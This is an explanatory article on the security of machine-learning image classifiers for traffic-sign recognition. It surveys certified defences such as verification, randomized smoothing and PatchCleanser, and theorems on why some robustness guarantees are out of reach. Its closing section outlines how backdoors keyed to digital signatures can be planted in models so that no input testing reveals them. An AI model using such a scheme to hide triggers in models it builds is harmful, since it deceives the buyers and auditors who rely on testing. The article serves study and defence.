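When NIST announced an earlier edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, it warned that developers had no foolproof defence against attempts to mislead their systems. It gave the example of a driverless car that steers towards oncoming traffic because of stray road markings. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), covers both attacks and defences, which it calls mitigations.

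According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*, NIST considers the lack of reliable benchmarks one of the main obstacles. It wants developers to test new mitigations against unforeseen attacks, but recognises that such tests are difficult and slow, so many evaluations are less rigorous than they should be. It also calls for research to make formal verification of machine learning cheaper.

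RobustBench is the kind of standard comparison that NIST asks for, but its CIFAR-10 ranking covers faint changes to photographs 32 pixels wide. To choose between defences for traffic sign recognition, a carmaker would need a comparable test that uses printed stickers and false signs filmed from a moving car, and assumes the attacker knows which defence is installed.

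## Guarantees that can be proved

A certificate proves that no change in a stated set alters the model's output for a given input. Unlike a test against known attacks, it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, so the defender doesn't have to guess how skilled the attacker will be.

### What a certificate says

Let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be the set of all versions of the input $x$ that an attacker could produce under the threat model. A certificate for $x$ states that

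$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every }x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)$$

Even with a certificate, the label $f(x)$ may be wrong. A classifier that labels every picture a stop sign would get a certificate for every picture and any set of changes. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both certified and correctly labeled. An attacker can also make changes outside the certified set. A certificate for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value gives no protection against a black sticker on a white letter.

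A model's true robust accuracy lies between an upper bound set by attacks and a lower bound set by certificates. If an attack fools the model on 30% of test images, the model's robust accuracy is at most 70%. If the model labels 50% of the images correctly and has certificates for them, its robust accuracy is at least 50%. The remaining 20% could be vulnerable, or the proof method could be too weak to show that they are safe.

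High certified accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a car will classify its next picture correctly. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) certifies only clean test images with known labels, and uses the result to estimate how the defence would perform after deployment. On the road, nobody supplies the correct label, and the picture may already contain the attacker's sticker. *MRCert* (2026) proposes separate checks for clean and altered pictures, which are meant to let a deployed system certify its answers.

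### Checking every case

The most direct way to get a certificate is to analyse the network's arithmetic. Many image networks consist of weighted sums and simple switches called ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with 0. Once a verifier fixes every ReLU as on or off, the whole network is linear, and standard methods can find its lowest possible score.

Verifying a network is difficult because its ReLUs can be on or off in so many combinations, up to $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) for a network with 300 ReLUs. *Reluplex* (2017) includes a proof that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids an explosion in running time on the hardest cases. The Reluplex algorithm reduces the work by ignoring the ReLUs at first and solving only the linear part. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*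 (2017) explains that the resulting bounds often show that a ReLU can only be on, or only off, so the algorithm doesn't have to try both.

Bound propagation is faster but less exact. It starts with the range of each pixel value and calculates, layer by layer, the range of every number inside the network. Suppose that a tiny network has one input $x$, which an attacker can move anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and that it reports a stop sign when the following score is positive:

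$$s=0.55+\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

The first ReLU gives a number between 0 and 0.2, and the second gives one between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest score consistent with these ranges is 0.55 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.05, so the verifier can't issue a certificate. But the two worst values never occur together, because the first ReLU gives 0 only if $x$ is at most 0.5, and the second gives 0.6 only if $x$ is 0.6.

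The verifier can recover the lost information by splitting the problem at the first ReLU. If this ReLU is off, $x$ is at most 0.5 and the score is $0.55-x$, which is at least 0.05. If it is on, $x$ is at least 0.5 and the score is $x-0.45$, which is also at least 0.05. The score is positive in both cases, so the network is certified. The second ReLU needs no split because its input is always positive.

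This combination is called branch and bound. The verifier calculates bounds, sets aside every case the bounds settle, and splits the rest at another ReLU. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes Reluplex as a form of branch and bound. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the best tools now mostly use branch and bound with linear formulas as bounds, and run it on graphics processors.

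These tools have become much better at handling small networks. An early test case was a family of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Some of the original proofs took days, and others never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question.

### Traffic signs in the verification competition

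The 2025 competition also included three classifiers of German traffic signs, which labelled between 81.5% and 96.5% of ordinary test signs correctly. Each classifier was tested on three randomly chosen pictures with five perturbation budgets, from 1 to 15 (apparently brightness steps out of 255), making 45 cases with a time limit of 480 seconds each. Kaulen and colleagues list results for one tool, α,β-CROWN, which proved none of the cases safe, found a counterexample in 43 and left two undecided. Nine cases used the smallest budget, and in at least seven of them a change of 1 was enough to cause a misclassification.

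The tool worked here, since a counterexample settles a case as well as a proof does. The classifiers were weak. Their designers had restricted most of the weights to +1 or −1 so that the classifiers would run on cheap hardware, and the competition report mentions no training against attacks.

Networks trained to resist attacks are easier to certify. In another test, α,β-CROWN certified 125 of 200 CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 1/255, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. The two networks tested had fewer than 80,000 parameters each and labelled only about 60% of clean images correctly. The test's designers had also removed images that a strong attack could alter to fool the networks and images that a simple verifier could already certify, so 125 out of 200 is not a certified accuracy.

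Verifiers are software and can give wrong results. One set of 50 cases contained only networks with a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof had to be wrong. NeuralSAT, which came second in the competition, reported 12 proofs, and another tool, CORA, reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own developers had designed the test. The organisers also found that rounding can make the same input a counterexample on one computer and not on another. A carmaker would therefore need to verify the network using the arithmetic of the chip that runs it in the car.

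### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network altogether. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs an ordinary classifier $f$ on each copy, and returns the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$$

The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently for each pixel value. Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for this method, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest possible one. If the top label has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other label has a probability of at most $p_B$, then $g$ returns the same label for every change with an $L_2$ size below

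$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. In practice the researchers set $p_B=1-p_A$, which reduces the formula to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that an attacker would most like to face, among all those that give the top label to a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies. It turns out to be a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the attacker's change $\delta$. After the change, even this classifier still gives the top label with probability

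$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

With noise of 0.5 and a top-label probability of at least 0.99, the number in the bracket starts at $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$, or about 2.33. A change of size 0.5 lowers it to 1.33 and the probability to 91%. At a size of 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, the number reaches zero and the probability falls to 50%, so another label could win. This size is the certified radius. The proof uses only how often $f$ returns each label under noise, so it works for a network of any size.

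Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the researchers estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies. They used a lower limit on $p_A$, set so that each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. To establish a probability of at least 0.99, about 99.1% of the copies have to receive the top label. Even if all 100,000 receive it, the lower limit is about 0.99993, which caps the radius at roughly 3.8 times $\sigma$. Raising that cap to 5 times $\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies.

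The table gives the results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the best noise level for each radius.

| Certified $L_2$ radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Noise $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

These results date from 2019, when no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise, which explains the fall in clean accuracy. The ordinary classifier also has to train on noisy pictures, or it will misclassify most of the copies.

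Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100. But with that few, the smoothed classifier gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by making a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which leaves the correct label barely ahead. The certificate still holds, but for a car, getting no answer about a stop sign may be no better than getting a wrong one.

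### How large a sticker is in $L_2$

If a change alters $n$ pixel values by the same amount $a$, its $L_2$ size is $a\sqrt{n}$. A sticker over 5% of a 224 by 224 colour picture covers about 7,526 of its 150,528 values. If the sticker changes each of those by 0.5, halfway from black to white, its size is

$$0.5\times\sqrt{7526}\approx 43$$

A radius of 43 is about 37 times the certified radius of 1.16. The certificate would cover a sticker of this strength if it filled one pixel, but not if it filled two. More noise can't solve the problem, because with 100,000 copies, a radius of 43 would need noise with a standard deviation of more than 11, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. No sign would be legible through that much noise.

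Faint changes can fall outside the guarantee too. If an attacker changes every value in the picture by 8/255, the change has an $L_2$ size of about 12. A radius of 1.16 is large only for changes that are faint and confined to a small number of pixels.

### Why two rounds of masks are enough

A sticker can change the pixels it covers by any amount, but it covers only part of the picture. PatchCleanser, a defence by Xiang and colleagues, relies on this limit. Its threat model allows one square patch with any content, anywhere in the picture, up to a size the defender chooses in advance.

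The defence covers part of the picture with a blank square mask and classifies what remains. It repeats this with the mask in different places, so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever the patch is. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and the mask moves $s$ pixels at a time, the mask has to be at least $p+s-1$ pixels wide. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224, a grid of 36 masks works if each is 64 pixels wide.

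One round of masks is not enough, because the defence doesn't know which mask hides the patch. The attacker may control the answers under the other 35 masks, so a majority vote could easily go the wrong way. PatchCleanser therefore works as follows:

1. Classify the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each answer that differs from the majority, keep its mask in place, and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If every answer still matches the minority answer, return it. Otherwise discard it.
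3. If no minority answer survives, return the majority label.

A picture is certified if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every possible pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself, which takes 666 predictions. No patch of the allowed size can then make PatchCleanser return a wrong label for that picture.

At least one answer in the first round is correct, because one mask covers the whole patch. The masked picture is then identical to the clean picture with the same mask, which the classifier labels correctly.

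The second round always discards a wrong minority answer. One of the second masks hides the patch, so the classifier receives the clean picture under two masks and returns the correct label, which contradicts the minority answer.

The defence can't return a wrong majority label by default. If the majority is wrong, the answer obtained with the mask that hides the patch is correct and in the minority. Adding any second mask gives the same image as putting both masks on the clean picture, so all the answers agree and the defence returns the correct label in step 2.

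With a strong image network, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% for a patch covering 2% of the picture, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defence. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell to 59.0% for a patch covering 3% of the picture, 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels (about 8%), and 20.5% for a patch covering a quarter.

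The defence took 672 milliseconds per picture on average. A car at 30 mph travels 9 metres in that time, and a camera at 30 frames a second takes 20 more pictures. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but also lowered certified accuracy at 2% to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the defence on only some frames, or on several processors at once. *PatchCURE* (2023) describes how to apply the masks to the network's intermediate results instead of the picture, so the first layers run only once per picture.

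An older masking defence, Minority Reports, certified 74.3% of ImageNet photographs against patches covering 2% of the image, but it guaranteed only that the system would either answer correctly or raise an alarm. An attacker could therefore trigger the alarm every time, which Xiang and colleagues point out is a serious drawback in a car with no human driver to take over. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still ranked PatchCleanser as the best certified patch defence for images with one label, and extended it to images with several.

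### Masks that hide the number

A dog in a photograph is usually still recognizable with two squares of the picture missing, but on a speed limit sign the missing squares can hide the digits, which fill a small area in the middle. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 pictures from the German benchmark, with a patch covering 2.4% of each picture. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified almost none of them.

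The smaller network's error rate was about 3% with a mask near the edge of the picture, but between 50% and 59% with each of the four masks over the centre. A picture loses its certificate if even one of the 666 answers is wrong. None of the 651 speed limit signs in the test received a certificate.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on pictures partly covered by pairs of these masks, with extra weight on masks near the centre. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) had already improved PatchCleanser on everyday photographs with a similar method. The defence and the proof stay the same, so the certificates remain valid.

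| Network | Training | Clean accuracy with defence | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% |
| Small network | With masks | 93.2% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50 | With masks | 93.7% | 60.0% |

The ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, labelled 99.2% of clean signs correctly without any defence. The loss of 5.5 percentage points means nearly eight times as many errors on unaltered signs. The researchers also attacked the retrained ResNet-50 with actual patches, and it was 85.7% accurate with the defence running. They had designed the patches for the network without the defence, so a better attack would probably lower this figure, but accuracy on these pictures can't fall below 60.0%. The study is small, with one training run for each network and only digital patches.

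Training with masks can't bring certified accuracy to 100%. If one mask hides everything that distinguishes a 30 sign from an 80 sign, the classifier has to give both masked signs the same label, so at least one of them can't have a certificate. A network that still tells them apart must be using some detail the mask left visible, such as an edge of the digit, and that detail may be absent from photographs of other signs.

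### Would a patch certificate cover the sticker?

The sticker that covers 5% of a 224 by 224 picture is about 50 pixels wide if it is square. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of ImageNet photographs against patches up to 64 pixels wide, so those certificates would hold for this sticker whatever its colours. But the sticker has about twice the area that Saxena and colleagues allowed on traffic signs, so their certified accuracy of 60.0% doesn't apply to it, and the figure for a sticker of this size would be lower.

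Whether a sticker fits within the limit depends on how closely the software crops the picture. A sticker 17 cm square on a stop sign 76 cm wide covers 5% of a picture cropped to the edges of the sign. In the imaginary camera used earlier, from 40 feet, the sign is 104 pixels wide and the sticker is 23 pixels wide, so the sticker covers less than 0.03% of an uncropped picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.

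The whole scene is still hard to certify. With only 36 masks, each would have to be 339 pixels wide and 199 high, so a single mask could hide the entire sign. Masks of 46 by 46 pixels would leave most of the sign visible, but the defence would need 3,600 of them, and a certificate would take about 6.5 million predictions instead of 666. Finding the sign first and certifying the cropped picture takes far less computation, but a certificate for the classifier doesn't protect against an attack on the detector.

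Certified accuracy also falls when the defense must allow for several stickers or for long, thin ones. RP2 used several separate stickers on one sign, which a certificate for one patch doesn't cover unless a single allowed patch could contain them all. To defend against two patches, PatchCleanser uses every combination of two masks instead of each single mask, and a certificate requires correct predictions under every combination of four, or about 82,000 predictions with 36 masks. On 500 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for one patch of 2%. When Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture, including long, thin ones, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% to 49.8%.

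The strip of black tape in McAfee's test was only about 5 cm long, so it would probably fit within these limits. But the tape was on a speed limit sign, and the ordinary network in the German test received no certificates for signs of that kind.

### Certificates for detectors

A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier, so researchers have to choose which failure to rule out. *DetectorGuard* (2021) addresses attacks that use a single patch to hide an object. For each certified object, it guarantees that the system will either detect the object or raise an alert. As with Minority Reports, an attacker can still trigger alerts deliberately.

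*ObjectSeeker* (2022) certifies detections instead of alerts. An object is certified if, whatever the patch contains, the detector still draws a correctly labelled box over at least part of the object. Certified recall is the share of real objects that meet this standard. The defence can run without knowing the size of the patch, but each certificate needs a stated size because no proof can cover an attacker with unlimited power. A box over part of a stop sign may be enough to make a car brake, though it could give a poor estimate of the distance.

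Verifiers can also certify detectors against faint changes, but so far only very small detectors. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 61 of 72 cases for a shrunken version of YOLO that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. Each proof showed that at least one box would still report the same object with enough confidence. Another tool, NNV, reported 71 proofs, but some of its methods give only probable answers. On a different set of 200 cases, NNV reported 190 proofs while α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, so their results conflicted in at least 19 cases.

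All of these detector certificates cover only real objects. None rules out a box drawn where there is no object, so a detector could be certified on every real sign in a street and still report a stop sign where there is only a poster.

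## Proofs that some guarantees are out of reach

Saxena and colleagues could certify 60% of traffic sign pictures against one small patch. Better methods may raise that figure, but there are several proofs that some guarantees are impossible with any method. Each proof depends on assumptions about the pictures, the classifier or the available computing power, so it may not apply to road signs.

### Errors close to nearly every input

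One group of theorems shows that if a classifier gets a few inputs wrong, almost every input must be close to one of them. In the simplest case, which uses artificial data, each input is a list of 3,072 numbers, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose a classifier is wrong whenever the first number is above 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. Half of all inputs have a first number above 0, so an attacker can turn any of them into an error by adding at most 2.33 to that number. This change is about 4% of the length of a typical input, which is √3,072, or about 55. With a change of up to 4.65, the attacker can cause errors on 99% of inputs.

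The classifier's designer might hope to put the errors somewhere less accessible, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, rules this out. The errors in the example fill a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. No other region with the same probability has fewer inputs close to it. If the errors have probability $\alpha$, then the share of inputs within an $L_2$ distance $\epsilon$ of an error is at least

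$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\epsilon\big)$$

as Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) explain in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. For $\alpha$ = 0.01 and $\epsilon$ = 2.33 this gives $\Phi(0)$, or 50%. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines how large the change is by comparison. In three dimensions a typical input has a length of about 1.7, so a change of 2.33 would be larger than the input itself.

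Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a similar result for a classifier that predicts which of two spheres, one inside the other, a point is on. If its accuracy on the inner sphere is $p$, the average distance from a point there to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions. This distance is greatest when the errors form a cap around one pole. But in high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator. In 500 dimensions, the researchers trained a network that made no mistakes on 20 million random points. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

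This theorem does not limit a classifier that makes no errors. A simpler network whose design suited the problem learned a perfect boundary from about 50 million training points. With one million points, it made no mistakes in random tests, but most of the 500 coefficients that set its boundary were wrong.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any concentrated distribution, meaning one in which nearly all inputs lie close to any region that contains at least half of them. Suppose errors make up 1% of inputs. If more than half of all inputs were far from any error, concentration would put nearly every input, including some of the errors, close to that half, which is a contradiction. At least half of all inputs must therefore be close to an error, and applying concentration again to this half shows that nearly all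 inputs are fairly close to one. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) adds that, for some of these distributions, an attacker can find the errors in a reasonable time.

The same proof works for training data. An attacker who can read all $m$ training examples needs to replace only about $\sqrt{m}$ of them with other correctly labeled examples to turn an occasional failure of training into a near certainty. For a million examples, that is roughly 1,000, though the theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. This version requires only that the training examples be independent of each other, not that the pictures be concentrated.

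Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, did without the assumption that the classifier makes errors. They treated a picture as a point in a cube, with one dimension for each pixel value from 0 to 1. Let $U$ be the highest density that a class of pictures reaches anywhere in the cube, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has $U=1$. If the classifier gives that label to no more than half the cube, then it either already mislabels a random picture from the class or will do so after a change of $L_2$ size at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least

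$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

At least half the cube has some other label, and nearly all of the cube lies within a short distance of that half. The remaining safe region is tiny, and the share of the class inside it is at most $U$ times its volume.

With $U=1$ and $\epsilon=2$, fewer than one picture in a million is safe. But real classes have a far higher $U$. If the pictures in a class use only half the range of each pixel value, they fill $2^{-3072}$ of the cube. $U$ is then at least $2^{3072}$, and the theorem guarantees nothing until $\epsilon$ reaches about 26. A change that large could shift every pixel value by 0.47, almost half the range from black to white.

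### Are photographs concentrated?

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption on real images by searching for a region that contained about 5% of CIFAR-10 but had few other images close to it. The best region they found held 5.94% of test images, and 18.13% lay within the attack budget (8/255) of it. A classifier that made errors only in this region would have a robust accuracy of almost 82%. Prescott and colleagues searched among half-spaces instead and raised this figure to more than 93%. The best trained model on RobustBench reaches 73.71%, so concentration can't explain most of its errors under attack.

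Both searches found regions, but neither produced a classifier whose errors stay inside one. Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that learning such a classifier may be very difficult or even infeasible.

Shafahi and colleagues showed that having many pixels doesn't by itself make errors unavoidable. They enlarged pictures of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. If the attacker's budget grows in proportion to the picture's side length, the best possible classifier is exactly as hard to fool on the enlarged pictures as on the originals. But ordinary training produced classifiers that were much easier to fool on the larger pictures, so the weakness came from the training.

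*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must fit almost entirely into a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* reports that real image classes shrink this way as resolution rises, yet attacks on them still get easier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere theorem probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

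The Gaussian theorem does apply to noisy copies of an image, because the noise comes from a bell curve. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) considers noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.54. If a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error. A change of 0.23 spread evenly over the image is about one brightness step per pixel value. The formula for randomized smoothing gives the same 0.23 as a certified radius, because a half-space is the extreme case in both proofs.

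Ford and colleagues then measured the distance from clean images to the nearest error they could find. For most images, it was close to what it would be if the errors filled a half-space. In a half-space, doubling that distance from 0.23 to 0.46 would require cutting the error rate on noisy images from 1% to less than 2 in a million.

A more recent theorem makes assumptions about the network instead of the pictures. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that a common type of image network has adversarial examples when its weights are random, at any fixed depth and any width. The theorem doesn't cover networks after training, because training changes the weights.

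### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

Resistant models make more errors on clean images, and one might blame imperfect training. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in some problems no training method can avoid the loss. In their example, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

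$$x_1=\begin{cases}\;\;\,y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

With $p$ = 0.95, $d$ = 3,072 and $\eta$ = 0.054, each weak feature is almost useless to the classifier on its own, but their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta$, or 0.108, can move the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The weak features then look exactly like those of the opposite class, and their average gives the right label only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.108 is too small to reverse its sign.

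Consider inputs with a strong feature of +1 and weak features from class −1. Clean inputs from class −1 look like this 5% of the time, and attacked inputs from class +1 look like this 95% of the time. The classifier can't tell them apart, so it is right on the attacked inputs only when it is wrong on the clean ones. The attacked inputs are 19 times as common, so a classifier with a clean error rate of $\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$. If its clean accuracy is 99%, its robust accuracy can't exceed 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 95%.

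The proof works because the attacker can make one class look exactly like the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that real image classes are too far apart for this, because in four image collections the distance between images of different classes was much larger than the changes researchers usually allow. If every two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can give each image the label of the nearest class. A change smaller than $r$ leaves the original class nearest, so the classifier is both accurate and robust.

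This reply shows that the two goals are compatible on those images, but the classifier in the proof requires the location of every image in each class. A real classifier has to estimate those locations from its training images, and it may need many more images to be robust. The reply also doesn't cover stickers, which change some pixel values by far more than the usual budgets allow.

### More data and more computation

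*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) describes a problem in which one training example is enough for ordinary accuracy but not for robust accuracy. The two classes have opposite averages, and each example is its class average plus random noise. Suppose an input has 3,072 values, each averaging +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.7. A linear classifier can use a single example as its weights. A new input of the same class then scores about 3,072 on average, and the classifier labels more than 99.9% of new inputs correctly.

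An attacker who can change each input value by 0.5 can lower the score by half the sum of the weights' absolute values. The noise in the single example makes the weights much larger than they should be, so the attacker can lower the score by about 4,700, and accuracy falls to about 2%. Averaging ten examples removes most of the noise, so the attacker can lower the score by only about 1,900, and the classifier is again more than 99.9% accurate, even under attack.

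Every learning method needs the extra data. According to *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), if the noise grows with the number of values $d$ so that one example is still just enough for ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy requires a number of examples proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

In other problems the gap is unlimited. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes cases where choosing the classifier with the lowest training loss under attack fails no matter how many examples there are. It also proves that, in some problems, ignoring a tiny share of the possible changes means that learning needs only as many examples as ordinary learning. That helps against accidents, but an attacker will look for the changes left out of training.

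Two theorems are more encouraging. Both use the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible combination. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed for robust learning grows only in proportion to the VC dimension divided by the acceptable error rate. The method trains several classifiers on random selections of the data and takes a majority vote. It avoids the failures just described because the vote may be a more complicated function than any classifier in the original family. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, robust learning needs the same number of examples as ordinary learning, apart from a constant factor.

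These results are consistent with the earlier one. Linear classifiers with 3,072 inputs have a VC dimension of about 3,072, so even ordinary learning requires thousands of examples in the worst case. The 2018 problem is exceptionally easy for ordinary learning, but requiring robustness removes that advantage.

Computation may be a more serious obstacle than data. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a problem that a simple linear classifier can learn when no adversary alters the inputs. A robust classifier also exists, and a few examples contain enough information to identify it. But no efficient algorithm can find it from averages over the data alone, a restriction called the statistical query model. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that robust learning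 is also hard for a similar problem under a standard cryptographic assumption, even though its robust classifier can withstand changes about as large as the inputs themselves. The researchers built both problems to be hard, and nobody has shown that reading road signs resembles them.

Robust models may also have to be larger. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends an earlier theorem to classifiers. The theorem is that a model needs far more parameters to fit its training data smoothly than just to fit it. Its original proof assumes that the data are concentrated, which is doubtful for photographs given the measurements on CIFAR-10.

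### What counts as the same sign

A guarantee can also be impossible because it covers changes that alter the correct label. If two pictures have different meanings and differ only by an allowed change, no classifier can label both correctly and also keep its label under every allowed change. McAfee's strip of tape nearly produced such a pair, since with slightly more tape the 35 sign would read 85. A model guaranteed to answer "35" whatever an attacker does with that slightly larger amount of tape would also answer "35" for some signs that say 85.

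*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) demonstrates this problem in trained models. Tramèr and others made small changes to pictures that led people to label them differently, while models trained or certified to resist changes of that size kept the old label. Defences that make a model ignore small changes make it less accurate against this attack.

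The theorems on concentration define a successful attack differently. Mahloujifar and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the classifier's label is wrong for the altered picture. Shafahi and colleagues count it as successful if the label differs from the class of the original picture. Under the second definition, even a perfect classifier can have adversarial examples, because if an attacker turns one road sign into another, the classifier's correct label for the new sign counts as an error. The two definitions agree only when the allowed changes never affect a picture's correct label.

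The meaning of a road sign depends on more than how it looks. A road crew may cover a speed limit with a sticker showing a lower one during repairs, and a vandal may use an identical sticker. The car should obey the crew's sticker and ignore the vandal's, but a classifier receives the same pixels in both cases. To certify that a car reads a sign the same way after any harmless alteration, a manufacturer would need a precise rule for which alterations are harmless, and nobody has written one.

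### Detecting attacks

A detector doesn't have to recover the original label, so its job may seem easier than a classifier's. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), by Tramèr, proves that the difference is small if computing time is unlimited. Suppose that a system accepts every clean picture and labels it correctly, and that for every change of up to $\epsilon$ it either gives the correct label or rejects the picture. Anyone can turn it into a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of up to $\epsilon/2$:

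1. Take the possibly altered picture and search all pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the system accepts.
2. Return the label of that picture.

The search always succeeds, because the system accepts the clean original, which is within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered picture. Any other accepted picture the search finds is also within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered one, so it is within $\epsilon$ of the original. The system correctly labels every picture it accepts within that distance.

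A detector that works at 8/255 would therefore prove that a robust classifier exists at 4/255. If a defence's reported detection is much better than known classifiers would suggest, its tests may have been too weak. But the classifier in the proof has to search through nearby images, which is far too slow to run. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, which gives about $10^{2931}$ images to check. So the theorem leaves open whether a fast detector could exist where no fast robust classifier does.

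### Backdoors that no test can find

In *BadNets*, a buyer who had an untampered model for comparison might have noticed the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and others, describes backdoors that such comparisons can't reveal. One construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker modifies an untampered model so that it returns the attacker's label if the fine details of an input contain a valid signature, and otherwise answers as before. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester would have to forge a signature, so finding the backdoor by submitting inputs is infeasible if forgery is.

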